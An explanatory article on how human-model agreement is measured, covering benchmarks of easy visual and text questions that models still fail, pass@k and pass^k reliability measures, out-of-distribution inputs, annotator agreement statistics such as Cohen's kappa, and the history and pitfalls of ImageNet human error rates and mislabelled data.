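# Simple mistakes of neural networks that people do not make, and how to measure human-model agreement across all inputs

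## Matching people on a benchmark and matching them on every input

Human-model agreement is how closely a neural network's outputs match people's judgments of the same inputs. Researchers usually estimate it by comparing the model's score with that of a group of people on a benchmark, a fixed collection of questions or images with known answers. A model can match or beat people on a benchmark and still fail on an input that almost anyone would find easy.

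*Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) collected 522 questions about what an image or a video clip implies without showing it. People answered 93.1% of them correctly. The best result among 25 models was 53.6%, from GPT-6 Astra, one of OpenAI's strongest models of 2026, with its reasoning effort at the maximum. One question was whether a diver pictured among corals could see a black fish just above the tallest coral. GPT-6 Astra answered yes, reasoning that the fish was in front of the diver with a clear line of sight. But the diver is swimming towards the right of the picture, and the fish is behind the diver.

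The model that made the mistake about the diver is generally capable at vision. *Hard Vision, Easy Vision* (2026) covers its results on 55 computer-vision benchmarks, and on several tasks it approaches or reaches the available reference levels. Its mistake therefore raises the questions of whether mistakes of this kind persist as models improve, and how anyone could measure agreement between models and people beyond the few thousand items of a test.

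### Classifiers, thresholds and test sets

Much of the work on the second question uses classifiers, models that sort inputs into classes. *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions* (Hardt and Recht, 2021) describes an early one, the Perceptron, which the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt developed in 1957. It read a 20-by-20-pixel image through 400 light sensors and computed a weighted sum of the pixel values. If the sum was positive, the machine put the image in one class, and otherwise it put the image in the other. Whenever it misclassified a training image, it adjusted the weights.

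Modern networks compute a much more complicated function of the pixels, but the last step is similar. For a yes-or-no task such as "is this a handwritten 1?", the network turns the whole image into one raw score, the logit. A standard formula, 1/(1 + e^−z), converts a logit z into a probability, so a logit of 0 becomes 50%, 5 becomes 99.3%, and −5 becomes 0.7%. Someone chooses a threshold, and the model accepts an image as a 1 if its logit is at or above that threshold and rejects it otherwise. A "confident" acceptance means only that the logit is far above the threshold.

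To find out how well a classifier works, researchers run it on a test set, a collection of labelled examples that they kept out of training. The standard small example is MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits in grey, 28 by 28 pixels each, with 10,000 images in its test set. The simplest score is accuracy, the share of test images that the model labels correctly. Precision and recall are more informative. Precision is the share of the inputs the model accepts that people also accept, and recall is the share of the inputs people accept that the model also accepts. Suppose that a classifier for the digit 1 runs on 1,000 images, with these (invented) results:

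| | People accept as a 1 | People do not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model accepts as a 1 | 90 | 30 | 120 |
| Model rejects | 10 | 870 | 880 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Precision is 90 out of 120, or 75%. Recall is 90 out of 100, or 90%. Accuracy is 960 out of 1,000, or 96%, but a model that rejected every image would reach 90%. Raising the threshold makes the model accept fewer images. This lowers recall or leaves it unchanged, and it usually raises precision because the doubtful images drop out first.

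All these figures depend on which images are in the test set. MNIST's test images resemble its training images. An out-of-distribution input is one unlike those the model was trained on, such as a picture of a shoe for a digit classifier. In *OMNIINPUT*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained several small networks to tell 1s from 0s, then kept the 1s in the test set and replaced the 0s with other kinds of image. They scored four networks on a scale that combines precision and recall across all thresholds, where 100 is perfect. With ordinary 0s, the four scored between 99.81 and 100. With cursive Japanese characters instead, the scores ranged from 92.03 to 99.99 and the order changed. One of the two networks with a perfect score on the ordinary test came last, and the network that had come third came first. Other replacement sets gave other rankings. Adding another test set therefore helps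 only to a limited extent, because somebody has to choose those images too.

### How many inputs there are

The input space is the set of every input a model could be given. An MNIST-sized image has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels, each with one of 256 grey levels, so there are 256⁷⁸⁴ possible images, or about 10¹⁸⁸⁸. For comparison, Liu and colleagues put the number of atoms in the universe at about 10⁸¹. The 10,000 images in the MNIST test set make up roughly one part in 10¹⁸⁸⁴ of the input space.

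Nearly all of those images are meaningless noise, which a digit classifier arguably doesn't need to handle, but even the images that people find perfectly clear are far too numerous to test. If each pixel of a single handwritten 1 can either stay as it is or move by one grey level, a change too small for people to notice, there are at least 2⁷⁸⁴ images (about 10²³⁶) that all look like the same 1.

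MNIST is also a toy dataset. There are about 10³⁶²⁵⁰⁷ possible colour images of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size for image classifiers. For text, a vocabulary of 100,000 word pieces gives 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible texts of exactly 1,000 pieces, almost all of them gibberish.

Nobody can check a model against people on every possible image. Drawing images at random doesn't help, because in practice every draw will be noise rather than a digit. Researchers have to search for disagreements deliberately, or sample in a way that reaches the rare images as well as the common ones. Liu and colleagues sampled this way to estimate precision and recall over the whole input space, but so far such estimates exist only for small or older models.

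### Three kinds of disagreement

In the diver example, the model makes an error on a clear input, where the right answer is not in doubt and people give it. Guo and colleagues include a similar case with a robot lying upside down, its wheels in the air. GPT-6 Sol, another OpenAI model, was asked what would have to happen for the robot to move by itself. It answered that the robot needed power and a program to turn the wheels. The human-written answer is that someone has to flip the robot over.

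A model can also give a confident answer to an input that people find meaningless. Liu and colleagues trained a small convolutional network (a design that scans an image with local filters) that correctly labelled 97.87% of the 0s and 1s in its test set. They then sampled images to which the network gave high logits for "1". The images shared a black background, but hardly any contained a digit that a person could recognise. The training data held only 0s and 1s, so training never penalised the network for giving a high logit to a black image without a digit.

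How much this matters depends on the use. A system that reads postcodes will rarely receive such pictures by accident. Liu and colleagues consider deliberate attacks, in which planted patterns that may look like noise could interfere with the recognition of a stop sign.

Finally, people and models may both make mistakes, but on different items. *FlowBench* (2026) asks about distances between objects in real scenes, and GPT-6 Astra did better than people in every category. People correctly answered 87.2% of the relational questions, such as which object is closer, but only 71.3% of the questions that involve a set distance, such as how many objects lie within it. GPT-6 Astra's accuracy fell less, from 94.2% to 85.6%. People and models answered different subsets of the questions, so the comparison is only indicative, but it suggests that human errors are more concentrated in questions about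 a set distance than the model's are.

People and models trying to tell real portraits from AI-generated ones can mistake real faces for fakes or fakes for real faces, and those who lean in opposite directions can be equally accurate. In *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 were more accurate than the average young adult. But some of the models in the comparison favoured one of the two answers more strongly than any person did.

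These disagreements call for different measurements. Researchers find errors on clear inputs by collecting easy questions or searching for inputs that break a model. They find confident answers to meaningless inputs only by trying inputs unlike those in test sets. To see whether people and models err on different items, researchers need to compare their answers item by item, because average scores don't show which items each got wrong.

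### What makes a mistake simple

A simple mistake is a wrong answer on an input that nearly all people answer correctly and without effort. Ease and near-unanimity are separate conditions. Most adults can do a long multiplication given time, but it takes effort, so a model that gets it wrong has not made a simple mistake. People answer questions about optical illusions without effort but are often wrong. Where people split between two answers, the human reference (the human answers against which a model is compared) is not near-unanimous, so neither answer from a model would count as a simple mistake.

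Judging either condition just by looking at the question is risky. *CueClash* (Dan, 2026) rendered a scene in which a pink cube stands nearer to the camera than a gap between two other objects. The gap is 1.85 units wide and the cube 1.12, so the cube fits through, but in the picture the cube spans 132 pixels and the gap only 60. Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash all answered that it does not fit. People might make this seemingly simple mistake too, because they would see the same misleading picture and, as Dan notes, human observers also correct for perspective only partly. Perhaps most people would get the cube right, but the only way to find out is to ask them.

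*An Exam for Active Observers* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) tested both people and models on 85 items, with tasks such as tracing a tangled rope or counting the fabric patches that match a template. Three people averaged 96.1%, against 10.6% for GPT-5.5 and 3.5% for Claude Fable 5. That gap is much too wide to be due to chance, but three people are very few to judge any single item by. Even if all three answer an item correctly, the share of people who can do it could be as low as 37%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Showing at the same level that at least 95% of people answer an item correctly would take 59 correct answers out of 59. The three participants also worked at their own pace, so their scores are better evidence that people can do the tasks than that people find them effortless.

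The question about the diver comes closer to meeting the definition. Guo and colleagues excluded questions that require calculation or specialist knowledge, and kept only those that reviewers unanimously approved in three successive rounds. They rejected about 85% of the 3,466 drafts. Twenty people then answered under the same free-form conditions as the models and recorded their confidence, which is a rough measure of how easy they found the questions. They were unsure on 63 of the 522 tasks. The 93.1% figure is an average over all the tasks, so it does not give the share of people who would answer the diver question correctly. Nearly everyone probably would, but the published figures do not prove it.

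Average human scores on easy questions can be lower than expected. *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four human raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt at a benchmark of elementary questions, while the best model reached 97.8%. Researchers also dispute the 5.1% human error rate often cited in comparisons on ImageNet, a large benchmark of labelled photographs. A model's error on an item that one person in ten also gets wrong is weaker evidence of a difference from people than an error on an item that nobody gets wrong. Distinguishing these cases requires human answers to the same item.

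### Why equal accuracy leaves the question open

Suppose a person and a model answer the same 1,000 test questions and each get 950 right. Both score 95%, with 50 errors each, no matter how many of those errors they share. The model may miss exactly the questions that the person missed, perhaps because those images are blurred. If the two sets of errors are statistically independent, they will share only two or three questions on average. They may also share none, which means the person answered correctly all 50 questions that the model missed. If other people also find those 50 easy, all of the model's errors are simple mistakes.

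Ordinary test sets leave out meaningless inputs, so a benchmark score does not measure how a model handles them. Two models with the same score may therefore differ completely in what else they accept, and even a near-perfect score does little to rule out mistakes on other inputs. Another of Liu and colleagues' networks, a plain multi-layer network without the image-scanning filters, labelled 99.95% of its test images correctly. Their samples suggested that it also accepts a picture of a 0 with black and white swapped as a 1, though most people would read it as a 0. The MNIST test set shows only light digits on a dark background, so it could not have exposed this error.

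## Easy questions and pictures that current models still get wrong

In 2026 several research groups built tests from tasks they expected people to find easy. The best model correctly answers about 98% of the questions on one test and about 11% on another, and on a third the best models do as well as people. The results differ partly because models have more trouble with pictures than with text. They also depend on whether a model has to be right once or every time, whether people and models did the same task, and how the researchers picked the questions.

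### Right once and right every time

Google DeepMind released Humanity's First Exam in November 2026. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) describes the test's 544 elementary prompts. One shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter of each word. Another asks how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The prompts form 136 families of four, each with a seed question and three variations. According to Faisal, the variations change the wording, the objects or the layout but keep the underlying logic. According to Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, the prompts in 79 families include an image and the other 57 families are text only.

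Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a model can answer the same question correctly on one try and wrongly on the next. Two measures deal with this. Pass@k is the probability of at least one correct answer in k tries, and pass^k is the probability that all k answers are correct. If every try succeeds with the same probability p, independently of the others, then:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

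pass^k = pᵏ

A model that is right 97% of the time would have a pass@4 (the chance that at least one of four answers is correct) of 99.9999% and a pass^4 (the chance that all four are correct) of 0.97⁴, or 88.5%. Its pass@4 would make it look flawless, even though it would get at least one of the four answers wrong more than one time in nine.

In practice the tries aren't independent in this way, because some questions are harder for a model than others. Suppose two models each score 97% on 100 questions. Model A has a 3% chance of failing each question on any try, while Model B always fails the same three questions and always answers the rest correctly. Model A's pass^4 is 88.5%, but Model B's is 97% because it gets the same 97 questions right every time. On pass@4, Model A does better, reaching practically 100%, while Model B stays at 97% because more tries don't help it with the three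 questions it fails.

Kelly and colleagues use a stricter measure, family pass^4, which credits a model for a family only if it answers all four prompts correctly on all four tries, for a total of 16 correct answers. Faisal reports that they collected six answers to each prompt, two more than the measure requires. A common way to use the extra answers is to consider every possible set of four. If five of the six answers to a prompt are correct, 5 of the 15 possible sets contain no error, so the estimated pass^4 for that prompt is one third.

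OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came first, answering 97.8% of prompts correctly on a single try. If its errors were independent, it would get 16 answers in a row right only 70% of the time, but it cleared 92.4% of the families. Its errors must therefore be concentrated in a small part of the exam. If it made no errors in the families it cleared, all its errors were in about ten families, where it got almost three in ten answers wrong.

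The top five of the 18 models scored between 96% and 98% on a single try. All five reached 100% on the lenient version of the family measure, which requires only one success, but they averaged 85.8% when every try had to succeed. Faisal reports that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon cleared 80.5% of the families, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cleared 73.7%, and the weakest model cleared 18.6%. Even the weakest model could solve nearly every family at least once. Rojas (2026) points out in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* that scores depend on how much computing each model uses for an answer, so the order may change with the settings.

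The same article reports that the best model fails roughly one in thirteen easy questions, but that rate is for whole families of four questions, each tried four times. On a single try at a single question, GPT-6.2 Astra is wrong about once in 45.

Which figure matters depends on the use. For someone who asks one question, it is the single-try figure. An automated process with many steps may need every step to succeed, and at 97% per step with independent errors, a process of 23 steps would fail more often than not. But the exam tests only single questions and answers, and the model's errors are concentrated in certain families of questions. A process made up of steps that the model always gets right could run for much longer, while one that includes a step from one of those families would fail often.

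People also took the exam, but under easier conditions. According to Faisal, the four human raters averaged 90.8% and attempted each seed question only once, and every seed in the final exam had at least three correct answers out of four. If that average covers exactly the seeds in the exam, about 50 of the 136 seeds each had one wrong answer, so those 50 may not be easy for nearly everyone.

The fair comparison for the raters' 90.8% is GPT-6.2 Astra's 97.8% on a single try, not its 92.4% for answering correctly on every try. Sixteen independent answers at 90.8% each would all be correct only 21% of the time. People would surely do better than that, because their errors also cluster on particular questions, but we can't tell by how much from single attempts. The exam is good evidence that the best models sometimes fail questions that most people get right, but not that they are less reliable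 than people.

### Most of the errors are in pictures

Kelly and colleagues attribute 73% of the wrong answers to visual perception. Misjudging a position, direction or path in an image accounts for 31%, and miscounting objects for 23%. The 73% is high partly because 58% of the exam's prompts include images, but the figures also imply that a prompt with an image produces at least about twice as many errors as one without. Letting the models reason for longer helped much less with perception than with text and symbols.

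Models do far worse on the 85 visual items from Zhang and colleagues, where GPT-5.5, the best of six models, scored 10.6% and people scored 96.1%. The 17 tasks, with five items each, include counting the closed loops in a tangle of rope and following a chain of arrows to its end. Zhang and colleagues designed the tasks so that no short description of the picture contains the answer, and an observer has to keep looking back at it.

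A program first draws an abstract version of each item with a known answer, such as a set of random closed curves. An image generator then turns the drawing into a realistic picture, such as ropes on driftwood, while keeping positions and counts the same. The official answer would be wrong if the generator added or removed a loop, but this can't have happened often, because people's answers matched the official ones 96.1% of the time.

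GPT-5.5 got nothing right on 11 of the 17 tasks, and no item was solved by all six models. With its reasoning effort set to "none", GPT-5.5 answered 2 of the 85 items correctly both with and without the pictures. Raising the effort to the maximum increased its accuracy from 2.4% to 10.6%, at nearly a hundred times the cost per item. Claude Fable 5 did not improve at 31 times the cost.

The wrong answers follow a pattern. On the counting tasks, the models counted too few objects, and they missed a larger share when the picture contained more objects. On three tasks that require listing the labels or regions along a route, the models usually went wrong within the first two steps, and none ever completed a route. Two other tasks require finding the differences between two similar pictures. At its three highest effort settings, GPT-5.5 missed every difference and reported no false ones, the same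 result as always answering "none".

These scores are for models that only look at the picture. Zhang and colleagues also tested coding agents, versions of the models that can write and run programs to analyse an image. Claude Fable 5 scored 50.6% as an agent, up from 3.5%, and GPT-5.5 scored 37.6%, up from 10.6%. The agents did best at comparing shapes, where a program can cut out a template and measure it. They did much worse at following routes, and all three agents scored zero on the tangled loops.

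In one case, a program treated the texture of cobblestones as part of the figure it was analysing, and the agent reported 12 enclosed regions instead of 10. In another, a program classified a shadowed hedge as an open corridor in a maze, and the agent accepted the resulting path even though it had produced a picture of the path running through the hedge. A person who glanced at that picture would probably have noticed the error. The agents took 12 to 15 minutes per item on average, and people took about 34 seconds.

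Some of these errors may fall outside the definition of a simple mistake, because half a minute of careful looking is not quite "without effort". Still, a gap of 85 percentage points is hard to reconcile with the high scores on Humanity's First Exam, where many prompts also involve counting things in a picture. The newest models on that exam came out after GPT-5.5, which explains an unknown part of the difference. Differences between the tasks probably explain a good deal of it too. A person can count a few coffee mugs in one pass, but counting many irregular loops or regions requires keeping track of which ones are already counted. The models undercounted more as the number of objects grew, which fits this explanation.

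### When people and models do different tasks

Computer-use agents, AI systems that operate software by clicking and typing, have to find the correct button on a screen. *GUI-PRIMITIVES* (Jahin and Parvez, 2026) tests this skill with 994 instructions about screenshots. Each instruction is paired with another about the same screenshot. One could be to click the element to the left of a certain button, and the other to click the element to its right. A model that always clicks the most conspicuous element would get only one of the two correct.

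On a checked subset of the items, five annotators picked the correct element 96.9% of the time, while the best of 19 models, Claude Opus 4.7, scored 32.4%. But the annotators chose between two marked candidates, so they would have got half the items right by guessing. The models had to give the coordinates of a point anywhere on the screen, and the point had to fall inside the correct element. Jahin and Parvez warn that the two procedures do not match.

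Depending on the model, 60% to 92% of the clicks landed outside both candidates. When a click did land on one of the two, it was the right one 82% to 90% of the time for instructions about left and right, above and below, nearest and farthest, and the order of items in a list. For instructions about whether something is inside a panel or covered by something else, the models did no better than chance.

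Jahin and Parvez then marked the two candidates on the screenshots for the models as well, and GPT-5's accuracy rose from 30% to 87%. This version is much closer to what the annotators did, and the gap on it is about 10 percentage points instead of 65. Most of the original gap therefore comes from failing to hit the right spot on the screen, not from confusing left with right. That is still a serious weakness in an agent that has to click on things. Some of it may arise because the companies that host the models shrink large screenshots before the model receives them, which can make small buttons hard to see.

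*StateSight* (Lin, 2026) tested people and models on three tasks, using the same answer format but different conditions. In the first, the observer sees a drawing of an unfolded cube and identifies which face will be opposite a highlighted one after folding. In the second, the observer counts the cubes in a tower, including hidden ones that support others. In the third, the observer counts the connected grey regions in a 10-by-10 grid, where squares that touch only at a corner do not count as connected. Thirty adults answered 20 items per task, and the models answered 300 per task.

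| Task | People | GPT-5.5 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfolded cubes | 80.8% | 59.3% | 53.3% |
| Cube towers | 68.8% | 33.3% | 18.7% |
| Connected regions | 64.3% | 28.3% | 7.3% |

People had unlimited time and could zoom in. Both models ran with their reasoning switched off, and GPT-5.5 received the images at low detail. The scores are therefore a poor guide to what these models can do at their best. When Lin asked the models to write out a derivation for 30 items per task, their scores did not consistently rise. The lack of reasoning may therefore not explain the whole gap, but 30 items are too few to be sure.

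The average scores also hide how hard many of these items are for people. Lin sorted the 60 items that people had answered by difficulty. At least 80% of the participants got 19 of the items right. Both models solved eight of these, only one solved another six, and neither solved the remaining five. Those five are the best candidates for simple mistakes in the test, although 80% is well short of "nearly all people". Fewer than 70% of the participants got another 22 items right. Both models missed 16 of these, but at least one model solved the other six, so the models sometimes succeeded where many people failed.

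An average gap of 36 percentage points on the connected regions thus says little about how often GPT-5.5 fails at something really easy.

### Questions that researchers keep because models fail them

Researchers looking for simple mistakes naturally collect questions that models get wrong. A test built from these questions is more informative about failures, but it makes models look worse than they are on easy questions in general.

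Suppose a model gets 20 of 1,000 easy questions wrong, and a researcher keeps only those 20. The model's original answers to them score 0%. If the errors were random, with a 2% chance on every question, the model will get about 98% of the 20 right on a new attempt. If it always gets these questions wrong, it will score 0% again. In both cases its error rate on the original 1,000 questions was 2%, which nobody could work out from the 20 questions alone.

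Humanity's First Exam used a filter of this kind. Kelly and colleagues used widely shared social media posts about elementary mistakes to decide which abilities to test. They then wrote new seed questions and gave them to GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Each of the five models had four tries, and a question stayed in only if at least one of the 20 answers was wrong. Reviewers also had to agree that the task was easy to explain, that people could solve it without expertise, and that a failure by a leading model would look absurd. This left 321 seeds, and the final exam has 136 families, each built around one seed.

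The filter mostly removes questions that the five models practically never get wrong. A question that each model had a 97% chance of answering correctly on each try would still have a 46% chance of producing at least one error among the 20 answers. The top models on the exam were also not among the five, so nobody picked the questions for the top models' errors in particular. But newer models probably share some weaknesses with older ones from the same company, and GPT-6.2 Astra would presumably score above 97.8% on unfiltered easy questions.

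The choice of the five models could also affect the ranking. Two came from Google, two from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, so OpenAI's model accounted for only four of the 20 chances to get a question into the exam. If models from the same company tend to fail the same questions, the exam contains fewer of the questions that are hard for OpenAI's models. The two top-ranked models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, are both from OpenAI. They may well be the most reliable anyway, but a panel with equal numbers from each company would have made the comparison fairer.

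The exam also filtered questions by human performance, keeping only seeds that at least three of four raters answered correctly. Some questions will have passed because the raters happened to do well on them, which inflates the human score in the same way that the other filter lowers the models' scores. Four new raters would probably average slightly less than 90.8% on the same seeds.

Items in the other visual tests were not chosen this way. Zhang and colleagues took five items from each of their generators, and Lin had a program produce all 900 items. Jahin and Parvez took theirs from annotated screenshots of real software and from a program that draws artificial screens. Their scores are therefore fair estimates for the tasks as defined, apart from the differences in procedure. But the researchers chose the tasks with likely weaknesses in mind, so a model that scores 10.6% on 17 tasks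 built to require repeated looking may do very well on most other visual tasks that people find easy. There is no catalogue of all easy tasks from which to draw a representative sample.

Selecting questions that models fail will also affect how progress looks. Google DeepMind is running a competition until December 15, 2026, with $50,000 in prizes, for everyday questions that models still get wrong. Rojas expects the winning entries to shape future versions of the exam. Zhang and colleagues write that they would need to tighten their tasks if models could describe images well enough to solve the tasks from a description. Both plans are reasonable ways to find new failures, but if each version is harder for models, the gap between models and people can stay the same while the models improve. To measure that improvement, researchers also have to run new models on the old questions.

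### Where the gap has closed

SimpleBench has kept the same questions long enough for models to catch up. It has more than 200 multiple-choice text questions about everyday situations in space and time, social situations, and trick wording. Nine people without specialist knowledge averaged 83.7%. The site's introduction defines the benchmark as one on which such people outperform the best models, so the gap was intended from the start.

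The SimpleBench team once wrote in its site's subtitle that everyday human reasoning "still surpasses" frontier models, and in the text that people outperformed every model tested, including the leader, Claude Fable, which scored 81.9%. The team has since struck out both statements, presumably because a later model matched or passed the human average, though the edited text gives no new score.

Even before the change, the difference between 83.7% and 81.9% was too small to show whether Claude Fable or the human participants did better. With about 200 questions, the choice of questions alone makes a score near 82% uncertain by about five percentage points in either direction. The human average comes from only nine people, which adds to the uncertainty.

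It is harder to say how the newest models compare with people on pictures. Humanity's First Exam includes GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and two versions of Gemini 4, but the published results for the three other visual tests cover only older models. The newest models Zhang and colleagues tested were GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Lin used GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, and Jahin and Parvez's best model was Claude Opus 4.7. Newer models may have closed some of these gaps but not others. GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, beat people on FlowBench's questions about distances but fell far behind them on Guo and colleagues' questions about what a picture or clip implies.

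## Where the human answers come from and how far people agree

Researchers need human answers to compare a model with people. They decide who answers, what instructions and options those people get, how quickly they must respond, and whether to keep all the answers or reduce them to one label. Most of the tests of easy questions described above relied on between three and thirty people, and the best-known human score in computer vision comes from one person.

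### Fifty answers to one picture

CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of colour photographs, only 32 by 32 pixels each, in ten classes such as cat, dog and truck. *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust* (Peterson, Battleday and colleagues, 2019) introduced CIFAR-10H, a dataset of about 51 human answers to each of the 10,000 test images in CIFAR-10.

The researchers recruited 2,571 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. After some practice, each person sorted 200 images by clicking one of ten labels arranged around the picture. Participants were told to be both fast and accurate but had no time limit. An obvious image appeared every 20 trials as an attention check, and the researchers dropped the 14 people who got fewer than 75% of these right. The other 2,557 gave 511,400 answers. A session took 15 minutes on average, or less than five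 seconds per image.

At that pace, some wrong answers are probably slips, and a person who saw only a blur still had to pick one of the ten classes. The researchers wanted small images because people rarely mislabel sharp photographs of clearly different things, so 50 answers about such a photograph would vary little.

Suppose 50 people look at a blurry animal, and 30 click "cat", 18 "dog" and 2 "deer". The majority label is "cat", but a single annotator would have given a different label 40% of the time. A soft label keeps the full spread of answers: 60% cat, 36% dog and 4% deer. A model that answers "dog" is wrong by the majority label, but it has not made a simple mistake, because more than a third of the people gave the same answer.

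A soft label also makes it possible to score the probabilities that a model gives to each class. The usual score is cross-entropy:

H = −Σ p(c) ln q(c)

Here p(c) is the share of people who chose class c, q(c) is the model's probability for that class, and lower scores are better. In the invented example, a model that matches the human percentages exactly scores 0.80. A model that gives 60% to cat, 4% to dog and 36% to deer scores 1.51. Both give "cat" the highest probability, so their accuracy is the same.

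The spread contains useful information about the images. When Peterson and colleagues trained eight network designs on soft labels instead of single ones, average accuracy on a set of less familiar images, such as zebras labeled "horse", rose from 49.4% to 51.4%. The gain is small, but after trying other ways of softening labels, they concluded that it came from the pattern of human answers.

CIFAR-10H has 51 answers per image, which is almost enough to show which images nearly everyone gets right. If all 51 people agree, we can be 95% confident that at least 94% of similar people would give the same answer. Deciding whether a particular error is a simple mistake takes many answers to that item. But benchmarks rank models by their averages, so spending the budget on more items can be more useful than collecting more answers per item. According to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems'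 *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, one label per item is optimal for benchmarking when annotators are unreliable.

### Agreement beyond chance

The share of items on which two people give the same answer is easy to misread when one answer is much more common than the others. Suppose that two people, A and B, check 100 images for a handwritten 1, and few of the images contain one:

| | B: a 1 | B: not a 1 | Total |
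|---|---|---|---|
| A: a 1 | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| A: not a 1 | 5 | 89 | 94 |
| Total | 6 | 94 | 100 |

They agree on 90 images. But if each of them had simply picked six images at random and called those 1s, they would still have agreed on about 89. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

The observed agreement p_o is 0.90. The agreement expected by chance, p_e, is the probability that both people say "a 1" plus the probability that both say "not a 1", if each keeps their own totals but answers independently. This is 0.06 × 0.06 + 0.94 × 0.94 = 0.8872. Kappa is therefore (0.90 − 0.8872) / (1 − 0.8872), or about 0.11. A kappa of 0 means chance-level agreement, and 1 means perfect agreement.

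If both people had called half of the images 1s and again disagreed on ten, chance agreement would have been 0.5 and kappa 0.8. The low kappa in the first case reflects real disagreement about 1s, because the two people agreed on only one of the 11 images that either of them called a 1. But it also depends on very few images, so researchers need a large sample when one label is rare. Kappas are also hard to compare between tests with different mixes of answers.

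Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to three or more people, and Krippendorff's alpha also allows for missing answers. Error consistency, which the next section covers, applies Cohen's formula to whether each of two observers was right or wrong. Cohen's kappa needs a fixed list of items. Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) could not use it in *LLMs as Span Annotators* to compare people and models that marked errors in texts, because each annotator chose which passages to mark.

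### How one annotator became the human error rate

The version of ImageNet used in competitions has 1,000 classes, 118 of them dog breeds. Competitors had five guesses per image and were counted correct if any guess matched the label. Russakovsky and colleagues (2014), in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, gave two people the same task, using an interface that listed all 1,000 classes with 13 example images for each.

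The first annotator practised on 500 images, then labelled 1,500 at about a minute each and got 5.1% wrong. The second practised on 100 images, then labelled 258 and got 12.0% wrong. GoogLeNet, the winning model of 2014, got 6.8% of the first annotator's images wrong, 1.7 percentage points more than the annotator did.

The 5.1% is accurate to about one percentage point for that annotator on such images, but it gives little information about anyone else. Of the annotator's errors, 37% were confusions between similar classes, such as related kinds of animal, and 24% occurred because the annotator didn't realise the right class was on the list. About a fifth of GoogLeNet's errors involved small or thin objects, such as an ant on the stem of a flower, and the annotator made no errors of that kind.

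The two people also made mistakes on different images. Of the 204 images that both labelled, only five were mislabelled by both. If an image counts as correct when either person was right, the human error rate on those images is 2.4%, compared with 4.9% for GoogLeNet.

In early 2015, Kaiming He and colleagues, in *Delving Deep into Rectifiers*, reported a model with an error rate below 5.1%. They called it the first published result to surpass humans on this challenge, but added that it did not show machine vision to be better than human vision at recognising objects in general. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) still gives about 5% as the error rate of "a trained human" and mentions that people sometimes call better results "super-human".

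Human accuracy is hard to treat as a single quantity. The ImageNet error rates of 12.0%, 5.1% and 2.4% each depend on who answered, how much they had practiced, which options they were given and how their answers were combined. No single setup is the natural choice for measuring the accuracy of people in general.

Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*, measured human performance again by training five people, all co-authors. The five practised on difficult groups such as terriers and monkeys, wrote a guide with entries for 431 classes, and could look at 100 example images per class. Each then labelled 2,000 images, half from the original ImageNet and half from ImageNetV2, a newer test set made by closely following the original procedure. People and models had one guess per image, and a guess counted as correct if it matched any label the reviewers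 considered valid.

| Images | Five people, lowest to highest | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| All, original | 91.9–97.3% | 95.5% |
| All, ImageNetV2 | 91.1–96.7% | 89.6% |
| Objects only, original | 97.0–99.1% | 95.0% |
| Objects only, ImageNetV2 | 96.7–99.8% | 89.1% |

All five people did better than the models of early 2015, by 3 to 9 percentage points, which undermines the original claim of superhuman accuracy. Each person's scores on the two test sets were within one point of each other, while the models scored 5 to 8 points lower on the newer one. People also had almost no trouble with objects. Of the ten images that all five missed, nine showed dogs and one showed a monkey.

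Three of the five people had reviewed labels for the test images earlier, then didn't look at the images for six months. The other two had never seen the images and still beat the best model on both test sets. But the models date from 2020 or earlier, so the scores don't show how today's models compare with people. The human scores also come from experts, who spent a median of 26 seconds per image and sometimes as long as 40 minutes.

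### When the label is wrong

A model can also disagree with a label because the label is wrong or several labels fit. In one ImageNet photograph, a bride and groom stand in front of a fence, and the only official label is "picket fence". Shankar and colleagues found more than one correct label for 18.2% of the original images they reviewed.

People's answers also depend on the question they are asked. ImageNet's makers used automated searches to find images for each class, then asked people to confirm them. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) found that annotators accepted another label at least as often as the official one for nearly 40% of the images. They were much less confused when they had to choose among several labels at once.

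Even a few wrong labels can account for many of a good model's apparent errors. Suppose 20 of 1,000 test images have wrong labels and a model correctly identifies 95% of the images. It makes about 49 real errors on the 980 correctly labelled images and disagrees with nearly all of the 20 wrong labels, so about 29% of its apparent errors are due to the labels. For a model that is right 99% of the time, the share is about two thirds.

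A collection of images that models fail on contains a higher share of these wrong labels. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) estimates that about 36% of the labels are wrong in ImageNet-Hard, a benchmark of images that are difficult for models. For part of the benchmark, the estimate relies on a single volunteer, and correcting for that volunteer's errors raises it to 44%. The exact share is therefore uncertain, but it is clearly large.

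Fresh answers from several people help to separate the cases, provided that the people answer independently and don't see the official label:

| Fresh human answers | Likely reason for the disagreement |
|---|---|
| Nearly all match the official label | The model made a mistake |
| Nearly all match each other but not the label | The label is wrong |
| People split between answers | The image is unclear, or several labels fit |

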